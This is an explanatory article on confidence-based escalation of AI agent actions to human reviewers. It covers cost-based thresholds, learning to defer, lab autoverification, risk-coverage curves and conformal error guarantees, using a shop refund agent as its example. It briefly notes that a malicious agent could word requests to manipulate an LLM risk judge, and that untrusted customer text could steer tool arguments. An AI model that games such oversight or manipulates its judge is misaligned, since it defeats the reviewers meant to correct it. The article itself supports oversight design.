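# Confidence-based escalation of AI agent proposals and non-blocking human review

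## What confidence-based escalation is

Confidence-based escalation divides decisions between an AI agent and a person. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools that act on the world, such as a payment service or a customer database. Before each action, the agent estimates how likely the action is to be right. It takes the actions it is confident about and passes the rest to someone who can approve, change or stop them. According to *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), the division goes wrong if the agent never asks, because its errors then spread at scale, or if it always asks, because it then saves nobody any work.

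### From draft to decision

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's AI customer-service agent that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the $60 back. The agent looks up the order, checks the returns policy and fills in a $60 refund. The refund is now a *proposal*, a specific action the agent has prepared but not yet carried out.

The proposal then gets a *confidence score*, a number from 0 to 1 that is meant to be the probability that the proposal is correct (or, if the shop scores whole tasks, that the task will succeed). Nothing guarantees that the score behaves like a probability. Software compares the score with a *threshold* and sends the proposal to a person if the score is lower, a step called *escalation*. If the threshold is 0.95 and the kettle refund scores 0.98, the payment goes out. If it scores 0.90, a person reviews the refund and approves it, edits it (for example, reducing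 it to $30 because only the lid is cracked) or rejects it.

An escalated proposal waits in the *review queue* until a reviewer gets to it. Meanwhile, the agent either stops and waits for the answer (*synchronous review*) or goes on with other work, such as the next customer's complaint (*asynchronous review*).

The shop's agent makes 1,000 refund proposals in an eight-hour day. A review takes 4 minutes and costs $3, and a wrong refund that goes out costs $60. (The figures are illustrative.) On a typical day, 300 proposals score below the threshold and go to review, so *coverage*, the share that proceed without review, is 70%. The 300 reviews take 20 hours and cost $900. Reviewing everything would take nearly 67 hours and cost $3,000.

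The shop learns something from each of the 300 reviews but very little from the 700 refunds issued without review, since a customer who receives $60 in error seldom reports it. This is *selective feedback*, where only reviewed proposals are found to be right or wrong. The usual remedy is an *audit sample*, a set of proposals picked at random for review regardless of their confidence. Reviewers also make mistakes, some of them from *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. For example, someone who has approved ninety refunds for cracked kettles in a row may not read the next complaint closely.

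### Two things a score can get right

A score is *calibrated* when stated confidence matches observed frequency, so that proposals scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. It has *discrimination* to the extent that it ranks correct proposals above incorrect ones, whatever its absolute values. A score can have one property without the other.

Suppose the agent drafts ten refunds, nine of them right, and one scoring method gives all ten a 0.9. The scores are perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the refunds are right, but they don't discriminate between right and wrong refunds. A threshold of 0.95 sends all ten to a reviewer and a threshold of 0.85 sends none, so no threshold separates the bad refund from the others.

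Suppose another method gives 0.60 to each of the nine right refunds and 0.50 to the wrong one. The ranking is perfect, but the scores are badly off because refunds scored 0.60 are right every time. A threshold of 0.55 would stop only the wrong refund, but an operator who treats the scores as true probabilities and sets the threshold at 0.95 would send all ten refunds to review. The operator can use past outcomes to rescale these scores, but rescaling can't rank the ten refunds that the earlier method scored identically.

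An agent also has to be well calibrated on each kind of case it handles, not just on average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave language models decisions from several domains and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. For GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, the implied accuracy averaged 80% and the real accuracy 78%. But the implied accuracy was 38 percentage points too low in one set of loan decisions and 27 points too high in one set of judgments about toxic Wikipedia comments. The averages were close because the biases cancelled out. A shop that used such a model would review too many proposals of one kind and let too many of another through without review, and it wouldn't see the problem in its overall figures.

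### The reject option

The idea of letting a machine withhold an answer goes back to work on character recognition in the 1950s. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem of risk, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Under such weights, rejecting a smudged character can be better than guessing at it. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave the optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate.

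If an error costs 1 and declining costs a constant *c*, the rule is to answer only when confidence is at least 1 − *c*. In the refund example, a review costs a twentieth as much as a mistake, so the threshold is 0.95.

Chow's proof that the rule is optimal assumes that the probabilities are fully known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they are usually unknown in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. For the shop, that would mean one threshold for damaged goods and another for late deliveries, if the agent's scores are miscalibrated differently for the two.

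The reject option has since grown into a small field. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for a model to abstain. In *ambiguity rejection*, the model abstains because the information it has doesn't determine the right answer, so more training wouldn't help. For example, two customers might send identical blurred photographs of their kettles when only one kettle is broken. In *novelty rejection*, the model abstains because the case is too unlike anything in its training data, as a refund claim on a product line the shop launched yesterday might be.

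A threshold on the model's own confidence is a type of what Hendrickx and colleagues call a dependent rejector. It uses the model's output to decide whether to abstain, so it is only as good as the confidence measure it relies on. A separated rejector filters incoming cases without using the model. Because it cannot learn from the model's mistakes, it tends to be used only for detecting novelty. An operator can use a separated rejector to catch unfamiliar cases, such as those about a new product line, before the agent drafts anything, and apply a confidence threshold to the rest.

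### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, regardless of who answers next. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) criticizes this and proposes learning to defer, in which a model either predicts or outputs PASS, and a human decides after a PASS. The penalty for each PASS is the loss the human would incur on that particular case. The paper also proves that ordinary rejection learning, which uses a fixed penalty, is the special case in which the human's loss is the same on every example.

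Their illustration is a model for detecting melanoma. The model is poor at spotting a non-pigmented form of the disease, so a plain confidence rule would hand those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's shaky answer. The same can happen with refunds. Say the agent is right on 80% of some awkward class of claims and the reviewer on 75%. Escalating one of them costs $3 and raises the expected loss from wrong refunds from $12 to $15. (The experiments in *Predict Responsibly* used partly synthetic data and simulated decision-makers, because real decision data were hard to get, so they show the mechanism and not how large the gain would be with actual doctors or judges.)

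In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) worked out the ideal rule for when all errors count equally and consulting the expert carries no penalty. The system should hand a case over when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. The confidence threshold therefore varies from case to case with the expert's expected accuracy. The expert may also have information the model lacks, for example because privacy rules keep it out of the model's data.

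Mozannar and Sontag go further and argue against training a model first and adding the handover rule afterwards. Their toy case has two groups of examples and an expert who is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained alone on all the examples fits neither group well. Trained together with the handover rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. Most teams can't do this joint training because they use a model that someone else has already trained. They can still compare the model with their reviewers if they have recorded what the reviewers decided and whether it was right.

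*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how later work extended the method to multiple experts, numerical predictions, and models that do several tasks. Selective classification, a closely related method, fixes the share of cases a model may reject instead of the penalty for each rejection. A team that can review only 300 proposals a day is in practice fixing that share.

### Automatic release in clinical laboratories

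Hospital laboratories have for years divided routine work between software and specialists without using a confidence score. In autoverification, called autovalidation in some countries, software checks a test result against a set of rules and releases it without human review if it passes them all. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, a US standards body, published a guideline on autoverification in 2006.

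*National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) gives Croatia's medical biochemists rules based on, among other things, the patient's age and sex, warnings from the analyser, the condition of the sample, an acceptable range for each test, and a comparison with the patient's previous result, which can reveal a mislabelled tube. One failed rule is enough to hold a result back. A critical value, which calls for urgent medical attention, always goes to a person, even when there is no sign of a problem with the measurement.

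Rimac and colleagues give as much attention to testing and oversight as to the rules themselves. Before going live, a laboratory should test the software with simulated cases just above, just below and exactly at every limit. It should also compare the software's decision on each result with that of its own staff, and closely examine any result the software passed but a person would not have. If results are released in real time, the laboratory must be able to stop the release at any moment. Staff should repeat the checks whenever the rules change and, at first, at least once a year even if they don't.

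Peking Union Medical College Hospital ran a system of this kind on thyroid tests, with numbers close to those in the refund example. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system passed 75.2% of 57,488 specimens over three months. After the team loosened some over-strict limits, the pass rate rose to 77.8% and the median time to a result fell from 122 minutes to 89.

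In the trial run before that, two senior technologists rechecked a random sample of 151 of the 4,540 results that the software had passed and found no misses. The true miss rate could still have been about 2%, or some 90 bad results among the 4,540.

### When the output is an action

A character reader that rejects one letter can carry on with the next, and nothing else depends on the outcome. An agent's output is usually an action in the middle of something longer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju observe that each tool call already contains an escalation decision, since by making the call the agent has chosen to act and not to ask. Before the kettle refund ever became a proposal, the agent had picked a customer record to open and a clause of the returns policy to apply, and no one reviewed either choice. (Their own experiments don't reach this far. Each task is a single yes-or-no prediction, such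 as whether a hotel guest will cancel.)

Errors compound across steps. If a case takes six steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all six right only about 74% of the time. A confidence score for the last step can easily fail to reflect earlier errors. For example, the agent may look up the wrong order and then correctly conclude that the policy allows a refund on that order.

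Coverage shrinks for the same reason. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, Çinpolat (2026) found that software at a Turkish university hospital released 71% of individual test results but only 21% of whole tubes, because a tube is released only when every test on it passes. The drop is smaller when there are few tests and most of them pass. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, four clotting tests passed at 92 to 94% each in July 2017, and 78% of whole samples passed. If the tests had failed independently, 75% of samples would have passed, so failures tend to occur in the same samples.

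If an agent had 70% coverage on each proposal and made five proposals per task, it would finish about 17% of its tasks without involving anyone, assuming the scores were unrelated. Per-proposal coverage is therefore a rather poor guide to how often a person will be interrupted during a task.

Some actions also can't be undone. The shop may recover a mistaken refund with a phone call, but it cannot unsend an email or restore an account it has permanently deleted. If it counts every mistake as $60 and sets a single threshold from that figure, the threshold will be too lax for permanent actions and too strict for the others. A crude but workable solution, similar to how laboratories treat critical values, could be to keep a list of actions that go to a person whatever the score.

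Sending the replacement kettle, emailing the customer and closing the ticket all depend on what happens to the refund. If the agent holds these steps back, the customer has to wait until the refund gets through the review queue. If the agent goes ahead, it is assuming that the refund will be approved as proposed, which can be wrong even when the reviewer doesn't reject anything. For example, if the reviewer reduces the refund from $60 to $30, an email that has already promised $60 is also wrong, even though the email was never escalated.

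## Setting the threshold for human review

The 0.95 threshold in the refund example comes from comparing two expected costs. If the agent carries out a proposal that is right with probability *p*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. If it escalates the proposal, the shop pays for a review. The agent should therefore act when

(1 − *p*) × error cost < review cost,

which rearranges to

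*p* > 1 − review cost / error cost.

If a review costs $3 and an error costs $60, the threshold is 0.95. A refund scored 0.98 has an expected loss of $1.20, less than the cost of a review. At 0.90, the expected loss is $6, so the review is worth paying for.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in Theorem 1 that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost. The proof assumes fixed, known costs and a calibrated score. A constant bias in the score shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and a small error in that ratio adds little expected cost. If the shop sets the threshold at 0.94 instead of 0.95, it loses at most 60 cents on average for each refund scored between the two, because a refund scored 0.94 has an expected cost of $3.60 if sent out and costs $3 to review.

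### Delay and reviewers' mistakes

The basic rule assumes that reviews are instant and always right. Suppose instead that each escalation also costs the shop *d* in delay, for example because customers write in again while they wait, and that there is a chance *e* that the decision is still wrong after review. Escalating now costs the review, plus *d*, plus *e* times the error cost. The threshold becomes

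1 − (review cost + *d*) / error cost − *e*.

With *d* = $1.50 and *e* = 0.02, it falls from 0.95 to 0.905. Both terms lower the threshold because both make a review less attractive. A refund scored 0.93 now goes out, since its expected loss is $4.20 and escalating it costs $5.70. A refund scored 0.90 still goes to a reviewer, but only just. (In practice *d* grows as the review queue gets longer, so the best threshold moves with the backlog.)

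The formula assumes that *e* doesn't depend on *p*, so the reviewer is as likely to end up wrong on a refund scored 0.99 as on one scored 0.60. Under this assumption, review is harmful for any refund scored above 0.98, because it replaces a smaller chance of error with a 2% chance. It may be more realistic to assume that reviewers catch a fixed share *k* of the agent's errors and never introduce new ones. The threshold is then 1 − (review cost + *d*) / (*k* × error cost). If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the threshold for a $60 refund is 0.906, so the choice of assumption hardly matters for a refund of that size.

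### Different actions need different thresholds

The shop's agent can also redirect a parcel in transit. If it sends an espresso machine to the wrong address, the shop loses $600. The basic rule gives a threshold of 0.995 for this action.

If the shop used a threshold of 0.95 for everything, a redirection scored 0.96 would go ahead with an expected loss of $24 to avoid a $3 review. The shop would also lose money by using 0.995 for everything, because it would spend $3 reviewing a refund scored 0.98 to prevent an average loss of $1.20. All the thresholds below use the same review and delay costs.

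| Cost of an error | Review cost only | With delay; 2% of reviewed decisions wrong | With delay; reviewers catch 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 0.625 | 0.418 | 0.297 |
| $60 | 0.950 | 0.905 | 0.906 |
| $600 | 0.995 | 0.973 | 0.991 |

The two assumptions about reviewers lead to different decisions when a mistake would cost $600. A redirection scored 0.98 goes ahead under one and to a reviewer under the other, because a 2% chance of losing $600 adds $12 to the cost of every review. Before the shop relies on either formula for an expensive action, it should find out how often its reviewers miss errors in high-scoring proposals. If a mistake would cost less than $3, a review isn't justified at any score.

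Different parts of a single action can also need different thresholds. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each kind of argument in a tool call. Untrusted text, such as a customer's message, may influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient or the account. In the example of the redirected parcel, a wrong house number would lose the machine, while a clumsy phrase in the confirmation email would do little harm.

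### Rules that override the score

The shop is better off sending every permanent account deletion to a person. In principle, the cost formula can handle an irreversible action like this if the shop enters a large enough loss. If deleting the wrong customer's account costs $10,000, the threshold is 0.9997. But showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.03% would take about 10,000 deletions without a mistake, and the shop will never have that much evidence.

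The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends the same for any high-risk or irreversible action. It also recommends enforcing the classification at the gateway between the agent and its tools. The rule then isn't part of the agent's instructions, so the agent can't override it.

*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) combines such a rule with a confidence threshold. Each tool has a risk score out of 10, and a task takes the score of its riskiest tool. A language model also estimates its own uncertainty about the plan. The task goes to a security officer if its risk is above 8 *or* the uncertainty is above 0.6. Reading sales leads and posting a count to a chat channel has a risk of 3, so it goes through when the uncertainty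 is 0.1. Changing a firewall rule has a risk of 9.5, so it goes to the officer however low the uncertainty is.

This is a design proposal without experiments. Fleming and colleagues have the language model work out the task's risk as well as its own uncertainty, which looks unwise because they also warn that a malicious agent could word its request to manipulate the model. Working out the risk only requires finding the highest number in a list, so ordinary code could do it and would be harder to fool.

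Spending limits can contain a mistake that the agent keeps repeating, which the cost formula can't do because it applies to one proposal at a time. If the agent misreads a returns policy that changed that morning, it could issue hundreds of wrong refunds, each scored 0.98. The 700 refunds that normally go out without review each day total $42,000 at $60 each, so a daily cap of $50,000 would rarely interfere with normal business but would stop a runaway error. A cap per customer would catch someone who splits a large claim into several small ones.

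Some decisions are outside the agent's authority, no matter how likely it is to get them right. If a kettle scalds a customer and she asks for compensation, the agent might correctly predict what the shop's lawyer would offer, but the shop hasn't authorized it to settle injury claims. This limit is harder to enforce than a ban on deletions, because the proposal may look like an ordinary payment. The system has to detect the injury from the customer's message, and it can get that wrong.

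### Acting now and reviewing later

In the two routes, or lanes, described so far, the agent either acts on a proposal or escalates it. In a third lane between them, the agent acts at once and a person reviews the action afterwards. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the damage from a wrong action the shop can still undo.

Suppose a later review also costs $3, and the shop can recover 80% of the loss on a wrong refund, perhaps because it can usually cancel the payment before it settles. If reviewers make no mistakes, a refund scored 0.90 costs $6 on average without review and $4.50 if the agent waits for a review ($3 plus $1.50 for the delay). Acting first and reviewing later costs $3 plus 10% of the $12 the shop can't recover, or $4.20. With these figures, the cheapest policy is to escalate refunds scored below 0.875, review those between 0.875 and about 0.94 after the agent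 acts, and leave the rest unreviewed. Without the option of later review, the threshold for escalation would be 0.925.

If the shop can recover only half the loss, either acting without review or escalating is always cheaper than the middle lane. The middle lane can be the cheapest option only if the recoverable share of the loss is greater than review cost / (review cost + *d*), which is two thirds here. The redirected espresso machine does not meet this condition once the parcel has reached the wrong house. The shop also learns from the middle lane whether some of the proposals that went out were right, a benefit the arithmetic leaves out.

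AWS also recommends three lanes, which it calls autonomous, notify and approve, but assigns actions to them by impact and reversibility rather than confidence. An operator can combine the two methods by limiting the available lanes based on the type of action, then using the confidence score to choose among them. The notify lane only requires that the operator is aware of the action, so if nobody reads the notifications, it works the same way as the autonomous lane.

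### The risk-coverage curve

To use the cost formula, someone has to put a number on how bad each kind of error is, which is often difficult. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to quantify how bad an unnecessary handover or a missed one would be. An operator who can't supply these numbers may still be able to name an acceptable error rate and then look for the threshold that achieves it with the fewest reviews.

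Operators can use a risk-coverage curve to set the threshold. They take past proposals that someone has checked, sort them from the highest score to the lowest, and calculate the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Suppose the shop does this for 1,000 refunds picked at random.

| Refunds sent out, highest scores first | Coverage | Wrong | Error rate among those sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
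| 500 | 50% | 2 | 0.4% |
| 700 | 70% | 7 | 1.0% |
| 900 | 90% | 27 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 60 | 6.0% |

The curve depends only on how the score ranks proposals, so the score doesn't have to be calibrated. A score that couldn't separate correct proposals from incorrect ones would give a flat curve, with an error rate of about 6% at every level of coverage.

The error rate on this curve is an average over all unreviewed refunds, while the threshold applies to each refund. The shop's 0.95 threshold corresponds to 70% coverage. A refund right at the threshold has a 5% chance of being wrong, but the 700 refunds above it have an average error rate of 1%. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.95 to get 95% of unreviewed refunds right will therefore review far more than that target requires. The opposite mistake is to review too little because the average error rate looks low. Raising coverage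 from 70% to 90% raises the average only to 3%, but the extra 200 refunds include 20 mistakes, so the shop would lose $1,200 to save $600 in reviews.

There is also a limit on what any score can achieve. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of cases that a system must hold back when its overall error rate μ is higher than the target α:

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

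With an overall error rate of 6% and a target of 1%, the shop must review at least 5% of its refunds, even if the score ranks every wrong refund below every right one. The shop reviews 30% to reach that target, so a score that better separated wrong refunds from right ones could cut reviews by up to five sixths. A better score helps much less when the agent is poor. In Kotte's tests on a set of trivia-style questions, small open models got 80% of answers wrong, and meeting a 10% error target would have required holding back at least 78% of their answers.

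### Choosing a threshold with an error guarantee

The 1% in the table is an estimate from 700 refunds, so the true error rate may be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method accounts for this. It sorts the checked cases by confidence and runs a binary search over possible thresholds. At each threshold, it counts the errors among the cases that would have gone through and calculates the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with that count. If this upper bound is below the target, the search moves to a looser threshold, and otherwise to a stricter one. The bound could be wrong by chance at any step, so the method divides the permitted chance of failure equally among the steps. It returns a threshold and an upper bound on the error rate that holds with a probability the operator chose in advance.

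They tested the method on image classifiers that are now long out of date, but the results show how much the coverage lost to a guarantee varies with the task. They set each threshold using about 5,000 labelled images and allowed a 0.1% chance that the guarantee would fail. On small photographs in ten categories, which the network classified with 93.5% accuracy, a 1% error target left 79% coverage. On photographs in a hundred categories, a looser target of 2% left only 21% coverage.

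The refund shop's observed error rate is 1% (seven errors in 700 refunds), but with 1,000 checked refunds and a 5% chance of failure, the method guarantees only that the error rate is below about 2.4%. With 10,000 checked refunds and the same pattern of errors, the bound falls to about 1.4%, but checking that many costs $30,000 at $3 a review.

Conformal methods are another way to get a guarantee from past cases without making assumptions about how the model works. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply one of them, conformal risk control, to AI agents. For the shop, the rule would be to pick the lowest threshold at which

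(1 + wrong refunds that would have gone out) / (1 + refunds checked) ≤ target.

With 1,000 checked refunds and a 1% target, this allows nine wrong refunds. The current threshold, which lets seven through, passes easily.

The conformal rule offers a weaker guarantee than the earlier method, though it appears to achieve what that method couldn't. The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the shop might have drawn, but not necessarily for the one it drew. The rule also divides errors by all refunds, including escalated ones, so a system that escalated 95% of its proposals and got all the rest wrong would still meet a 5% target. Any report of such a guarantee should therefore state the denominator.

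A related technique, Learn-Then-Test, treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test and limits the chance that the chosen one misses the target. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) used it on competition mathematics problems. One model's verbalized confidence took only a few distinct levels, so its accuracy moved in steps as the target changed and could not be finely controlled. An agent that scores nearly every refund 0.90 or 0.95 would have the same problem.

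When a doubtful refund goes beyond the threshold, the shop could have a stronger model check it before paying a person to review it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) used language models to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and passed uncertain comparisons to stronger models. On a dataset where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the system guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the comparisons.

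### How agent deployments break the guarantee

These guarantees all require that the checked cases represent the future ones. The usual condition is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together wouldn't change their statistical pattern. This condition rarely holds for long for an agent, because the shop adds products and rewrites its returns policy, the model's supplier releases a new version, and dishonest customers learn which stories get a refund without questions.

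Kotte tested what happens when the condition fails. In an experiment that mimicked gradual drift, fixed thresholds missed their error target in 15 of 25 set-ups, while a method that adjusts the threshold after each result missed it in only one. But when Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, both approaches missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. This was a severe test, since the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new data and the target was 10%. Still, if an agent becomes much less accurate, adjusting the threshold can meet the target only by escalating nearly everything.

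Thresholds are harder to set for agents that learn on the job. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital that updates its question-answering model every week and has promised that no more than 5% of released answers will fail an automatic check. Each update changes both the scores and the errors, so testing a threshold on last week's model gives little evidence that it will work on this week's. Controlling only the long-run average doesn't help much either, because a cluster of early failures already breaks the promise. The paper's method instead tracks the evidence for every candidate threshold as results come in and uses the most permissive one with enough evidence to support it. This requires an automatic verifier that can mark answers right or wrong as they appear, which the hospital has for dosages but a shop lacks for whether a kettle was really cracked.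 The guarantee also includes a margin above the 5%, which is largest at the start and shrinks as more answers go out.

What the operator counts as a case also matters. Because a score for the final answer can miss earlier mistakes, Opoku and Banahene treat the agent's whole run as one case. The steps within a run may then depend on each other, as long as the runs are exchangeable. In their most realistic test, a scripted agent (not a language model) looked up passages, sometimes used a counting tool, and answered questions. The target risk was 0.08. After they made the lookups harder, a threshold based on the final answer gave a risk of 0.355, and a fixed threshold based on the whole run gave 0.229. Their full method, which also reacts to drift, reduced the risk to 0.055.

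It met its target mainly by stepping in on 86% of the tasks, which left few runs that could fail. If the 0.055 follows the paper's definition of risk, which counts failures as a share of all tasks, then about 40% of the runs that went ahead failed somewhere.

An error guarantee for all actions together can also hold while the agent often gets a rare action wrong. If the shop's agent makes 1,000 proposals and 20 of them redirect parcels, an overall error rate of 1% could mean that ten of those 20 redirections are wrong. To prevent this, Rahman and colleagues propose setting a separate error budget for each type of argument and pooling only the rarest types. Each budget then needs its own checked cases, which take longest to collect for the actions the agent performs least often.

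The hardest condition for the shop to meet is that the checked cases include the kind of proposal that goes out without review. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the error rate under arbitrary change if it learns the outcomes of only the cases it releases. The shop is in a worse position because its feedback comes mainly from the refunds it holds back, while the guarantee covers those it releases. Auditing 20 of the 700 unreviewed refunds each day would cost $60 a day and supply 1,000 checked cases in 50 working days. If the supplier replaces the model during that time, the shop has to start again.

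## Getting a confidence score from an agent

The thresholds described so far need a confidence score, but a language model doesn't come with one. The operator has to decide what the score should predict, then derive it from the model's output, its internals or a separate check.

### One step or the whole task

A score can be the probability that a step is correct or that the whole task will succeed. In a long task these can differ widely, even if the step scores are perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example of six steps, each right 95% of the time, about 74% of tasks succeed because the errors are independent. If the errors always fell in the same runs, 95% would succeed, and if no run ever contained more than one error, only 70% would. A score of 0.95 for every step would be calibrated in all three cases.

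Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point with their own counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They also show that the error from multiplying step scores depends on how strongly the steps' errors are correlated. They found that the errors were correlated in runs of up to 50 steps by four models, so the product of the step scores isn't a safe estimate of the chance that the task succeeds.

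The confidence score from an agent's last step tends to overstate the chance that the whole task succeeds. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) proves this for a simple case in which a task succeeds only if every step is right, the errors are independent, and the last step is at least as reliable as the weakest one. The chance of success is then the product of the step probabilities. Since none of those probabilities is greater than 1, the product can't exceed the last step's probability.

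*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) treats an agent's uncertainty as a property of the full run and discusses several ways to combine step scores, including the product and the minimum. The method used can affect whether a refund goes out without review. If the six steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.80, 0.98 and 0.99, the last score is 0.99 and the average is just over 0.95, so both clear the shop's threshold. The minimum is 0.80 and the product is 0.73, so the refund would go to a reviewer under either method.

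For a refund, the score should estimate how likely it is that this customer ought to get this payment, given everything the agent has done so far. Checking only whether the refund follows from the order on the screen is too narrow, because the agent may have opened the wrong order. A forecast of whether the whole task will succeed is slightly too broad, because a later email could bounce without making the refund wrong. That forecast is more useful for deciding whether to let a run continue, though a low one doesn't show that a person could help. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on whether intervening now would change the outcome.

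Whole-task success is at least easier to label than the correctness of a single step. Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that a long task usually has many valid routes, so it's often unclear whether a given step was "correct", while the final outcome is known.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, so longer texts tend to score lower. A 40-token tool call for a refund scores 0.67 even if each token has a probability of 0.99. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.99 here. Other methods use entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over alternative tokens.

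These scores require almost no extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities, but the operator needs a model provider that returns them. If the provider doesn't, the operator can feed the agent's history to a substitute model and use the probability it gives the agent's final action, as *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) does for one of its baselines. The score then reflects the substitute's probabilities, which may not match the agent's own.

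A more basic problem is that token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that a model can assign high probability to the next word even when the underlying fact is in doubt. In the shop, an agent that has opened the wrong order will copy the amount from that order with token probabilities near 1.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested how well such scores predict task success for five models on four sets of tool-using tasks, including retail and airline customer service. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On the 114 retail tasks, the closest to the refund example, the average probability of the agent's actions gave an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.64, depending on the model.

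The method of combining turns made a large difference. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on telecom support tasks, the probability of the first action had an AUROC of 0.23, so it usually ranked failures *above* successes. The average over all turns had an AUROC of 0.73. The datasets are small and many of these figures have margins of ±0.10 or more, but an operator can't pick a formula from the literature and assume it will work.

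### Asking for a percentage

The operator can ask the agent how confident it is. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens if the agent gives the number along with its action.

The wording of the prompt determines what a confidence score means. In the main prompt of *Last Step Matters* (2026), the agent rates how likely its next tool call is to retrieve something relevant to the current step. In Hathidara's prompt, the agent gives the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. An agent could reasonably answer 95 to one question and 40 to the other at the same moment. *Last Step Matters* also compares asking for the score in the last field of the tool call, in a tag just before the call, and in a separate request. The separate request requires an extra model call but doesn't change the agent's own output.

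A variant called P(True) prompts the model to judge whether the work is correct and uses the probability of the answer "True" as the score. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses "1" and "0" instead and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If "1" has a probability of 0.72 and "0" has 0.08, the score is 0.90. This avoids the bunching of stated percentages at a few round values, but it needs access to token probabilities.

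*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* favours stated confidence partly because the model can give a reason with the number, and the agent can act on that reason, for example by looking up a missing fact. The evidence for the number itself is weaker. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) found that five models' average stated confidence lay between 0.83 and 0.95 and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. Stated confidence predicted wrong decisions with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.77. A tuned policy that escalated on confidence alone didn't change what any of the five models did.

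In the same study, for four models, a controller that used only indicators of the workflow's state did as well as one that also used confidence, and for the fifth it did better. The shop has similar indicators, such as whether the order lookup returned exactly one match. Lin and colleagues similarly found that on general agent tasks, stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

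### Running the task again

If an agent handles the same complaint four times and proposes a $60 refund each time, that proposal is probably safer than one that appears in only two of four runs. Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task once as the main run, then three more times with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and measured how closely those three runs agreed with the first.

Several definitions of agreement between runs have been tried. One compares the runs' closing messages, which can miss differences in what the agent did. Another, action-set consistency, divides the number of tools that both runs used by the number that either used. If one run looks up the order, reads the policy and issues a refund, and another does the same but also sends an email, the agreement is 3/4. This measure ignores the details of each call, so a $60 refund and a $30 refund count as the same action.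 A third approach has another language model read both runs and decide whether they reached the same outcome, which would catch the difference in refund amounts.

Agreement was often the strongest kind of score in the study, and the last two measures usually ranked highest. No kind of score was reliable for every model and dataset.

Three extra runs roughly quadruple the agent's running cost. They also can't be done on the live systems, because the shop can't issue four refunds to see whether they match. Bouchard and Chauhan used benchmark tasks with a simulated customer, but a shop would have to replay the complaint against a copy of its systems and invent the customer's replies. It could cut the cost by repeating only the final proposal from the same history, but if the agent had opened the wrong order, every repeat would be based on that order too.

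Three same-or-different comparisons allow only four scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so any threshold above 2/3 requires all three to agree. If the agent misreads the returns policy the same way every time, a wrong answer can still score 1.

### A second model as judge

The operator can instead give the whole run to a judge, another model call that estimates whether the agent succeeded. The basic prompt in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* gives the judge the agent's steps, tool results and final answer, and asks for reasoning followed by a percentage. Another version asks for a verdict ten times and uses the share of favourable verdicts as the score. Repeating the verdict is safer than repeating the task, which could repeat actions such as issuing refunds.

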